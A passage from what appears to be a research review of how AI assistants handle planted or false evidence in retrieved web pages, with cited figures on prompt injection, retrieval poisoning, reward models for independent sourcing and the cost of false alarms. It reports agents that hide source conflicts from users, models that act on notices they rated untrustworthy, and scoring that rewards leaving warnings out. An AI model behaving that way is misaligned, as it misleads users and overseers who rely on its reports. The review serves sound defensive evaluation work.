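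The untrained model followed injected instructions in only 5% of the cases that contained them, but its output contained forbidden content in 73% of all cases. It answered 85% of the questions correctly, so most of its failures were right answers accompanied by something false or unsafe. Training against injected instructions would not prevent most of these failures.

The 73% needs a caveat because the scoring software searched for forbidden phrases in the model's reasoning as well as in the answer a user would see. A model that wrote down a false claim while considering it could fail even if the claim wasn't in its answer. The software allowed a forbidden phrase only if a word such as "not" came just before it or a word such as "false" came soon after.

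That scoring rule could also discourage warnings. The sentence "the maker reports 99% removal, though independent laboratories have yet to confirm it" would be useful to the homeowner, but if the 99% figure were on the forbidden list, the software would probably count the sentence as a failure. The safest way for an assistant to score well is to leave out the false claim.

### Ignoring, abstaining and flagging

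A model can respond to bad evidence in several ways, depending on the situation. If a genuine laboratory report is available, the model can ignore the filter maker's page and answer from the report. If no reliable source is available, it can abstain from answering. It can also flag the evidence by telling the user that it is doubtful and why, for example that every page about the filter traces back to its maker.

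For decision support, flagging preserves information that the other responses lose. If the assistant only abstains, a homeowner doesn't know whether it found nothing or found something suspicious, and an answer that doesn't mention the suspicious source hides the fact that somebody is publishing false test results. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) similarly argues that when sources disagree, the right response depends on why they disagree. It sets out an expected response for each type of conflict and provides a benchmark that experts labelled by type.

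Rewarding a model for good final answers doesn't necessarily teach it to disclose problems. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) examines agents whose stored notes about a user conflicted with the written procedure for a task. In 89% of 1,383 runs, the agent didn't tell the user about the conflict. An instruction meant to help agents resolve such conflicts made them mention the conflicts less often. These conflicts were about what to do rather than which document to believe, but an assistant trained to settle disagreements between sources could also report them less often.

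Prompting may not be enough to make models weigh evidence and flag conflicts. *ConflictScore* (2026) tested three models on 100 questions for which the retrieved passages contradicted one another. Some prompts told the models to hedge, and the most detailed one told them to attribute claims and point out conflicts. The results suggested that better prompts do little to make models acknowledge conflicts, and that training may be necessary. In FORGE, Luo and Chen's sceptical prompt even made several models recommend the invented brand more often.

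### A reward for independent sources and named conflicts

The existing work closest to training models to flag evidence is Zhao, Hao and colleagues' *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026). They examined 256 answers from Yuanbao, Tencent's search assistant, that had all passed the service's own correctness check. A third of the answers cited several pages with the same origin.

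Their reward depends on how far an answer gets through a series of checks.

| Score | Where the answer fails |
|---|---|
| 1 | It has no relevant citation for its main claim |
| 2 | Only one cited source supports the claim |
| 3 | The supporting sources share an origin |
| 4 | It misses a conflict between the sources |
| 5 | It overstates or understates a consensus, or doesn't link a conflict to particular sources |
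| 6 | It weighs the conflicting sources badly |
| 7 | It passes every check |

Zhao and colleagues trained a small model to assign these scores, which agreed with the benchmark's labels 83.9% of the time. They then used the scores as the only reward to train Qwen3-8B to write answers from fixed sets of retrieved pages. A separate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged the answers. The average score on 512 questions rose from 2.83 to 4.19, and the share of answers scoring at least 5 rose from 19.1% to 40.2%.

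An answer can score 5 or more by pointing out a conflict, so the training does reward one kind of flag. But when all the pages repeat one planted source, it doesn't reward the most important warning, that the pages share an origin. In that case no truthful answer can score above 3. An answer disclosing that every page comes from the filter maker would score no higher than one that presented the pages as independent, and could score lower if the scoring model missed the shared origin. The reward also doesn't depend on whether the answer is true.

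Zhao and colleagues' main results don't show how often the trained model reported conflicts that weren't there. No published study seems to have trained an answering model to flag doubtful evidence in general and measured its false alarms.

### What false alarms cost

*Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 196 false notices, such as fake payment requests, and a genuine counterpart for each. The models rated a notice's credibility and were then asked to act on it. Even after rating a false notice untrustworthy, they carried out the harmful action 27% to 99% of the time, depending on the model.

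A warning cut Gemini 3.6 Flash's harmful actions from 29% to 7%, but it also cut the share of genuine requests that the model carried out from 89% to 48%. Whether the warning is worthwhile depends on how common false notices are. If 50 of 1,000 notices are false, the warning prevents 11 harmful actions (50 × 0.22) and blocks about 390 legitimate ones (950 × 0.41), or roughly 35 for each harm prevented. A flag is less disruptive than a refusal because the user can still go ahead, but people who see many mistaken flags may stop reading them.

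Kanaan and colleagues also trained two small models on 249 false notices paired with refusals and 249 genuine ones paired with the requested action. The training reduced harmful actions on real scams and false claims that were not in the training data, but it also hurt performance on legitimate tasks, to a degree that varied by model. The protection was weaker when the models did not have to rate the notice first. Asking for a rating was itself a safeguard, since harmful actions averaged 15 points higher without it. An assistant in ordinary use would not be asked for a rating unless its developer added that prompt.

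A separate checker could raise the flag instead. *Trustworthy RAG* (2026) describes an agent that gives each answer a trust score, and tests how well the scores separate answers based on clean documents from those based on poisoned ones. About 15 of the 100 cases in each run are poisoned, so a checker that never raised a flag would be right about 85% of the time. The calibration method sets the warning threshold so that a tenth of clean answers score below it. If new answers resemble those used for calibration, the checker will wrongly flag eight or nine of the 85 clean cases and correctly flag at most 15 poisoned ones. Poisoning is presumably far rarer in ordinary use, so most flags there would be mistaken.

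The system-card figures and the Instruction Hierarchy training discussed earlier both concern which instructions a model follows. They don't show how often a model repeats a false claim from a web page, how often it warns the reader, or how many of its warnings are wrong.

Developers could train and test models on matched cases like LaunderBench's, rewarding a model for warning the reader only when the claim has a single weak origin. They could then report both the share of doubtful claims and the share of sound claims that the model flagged.
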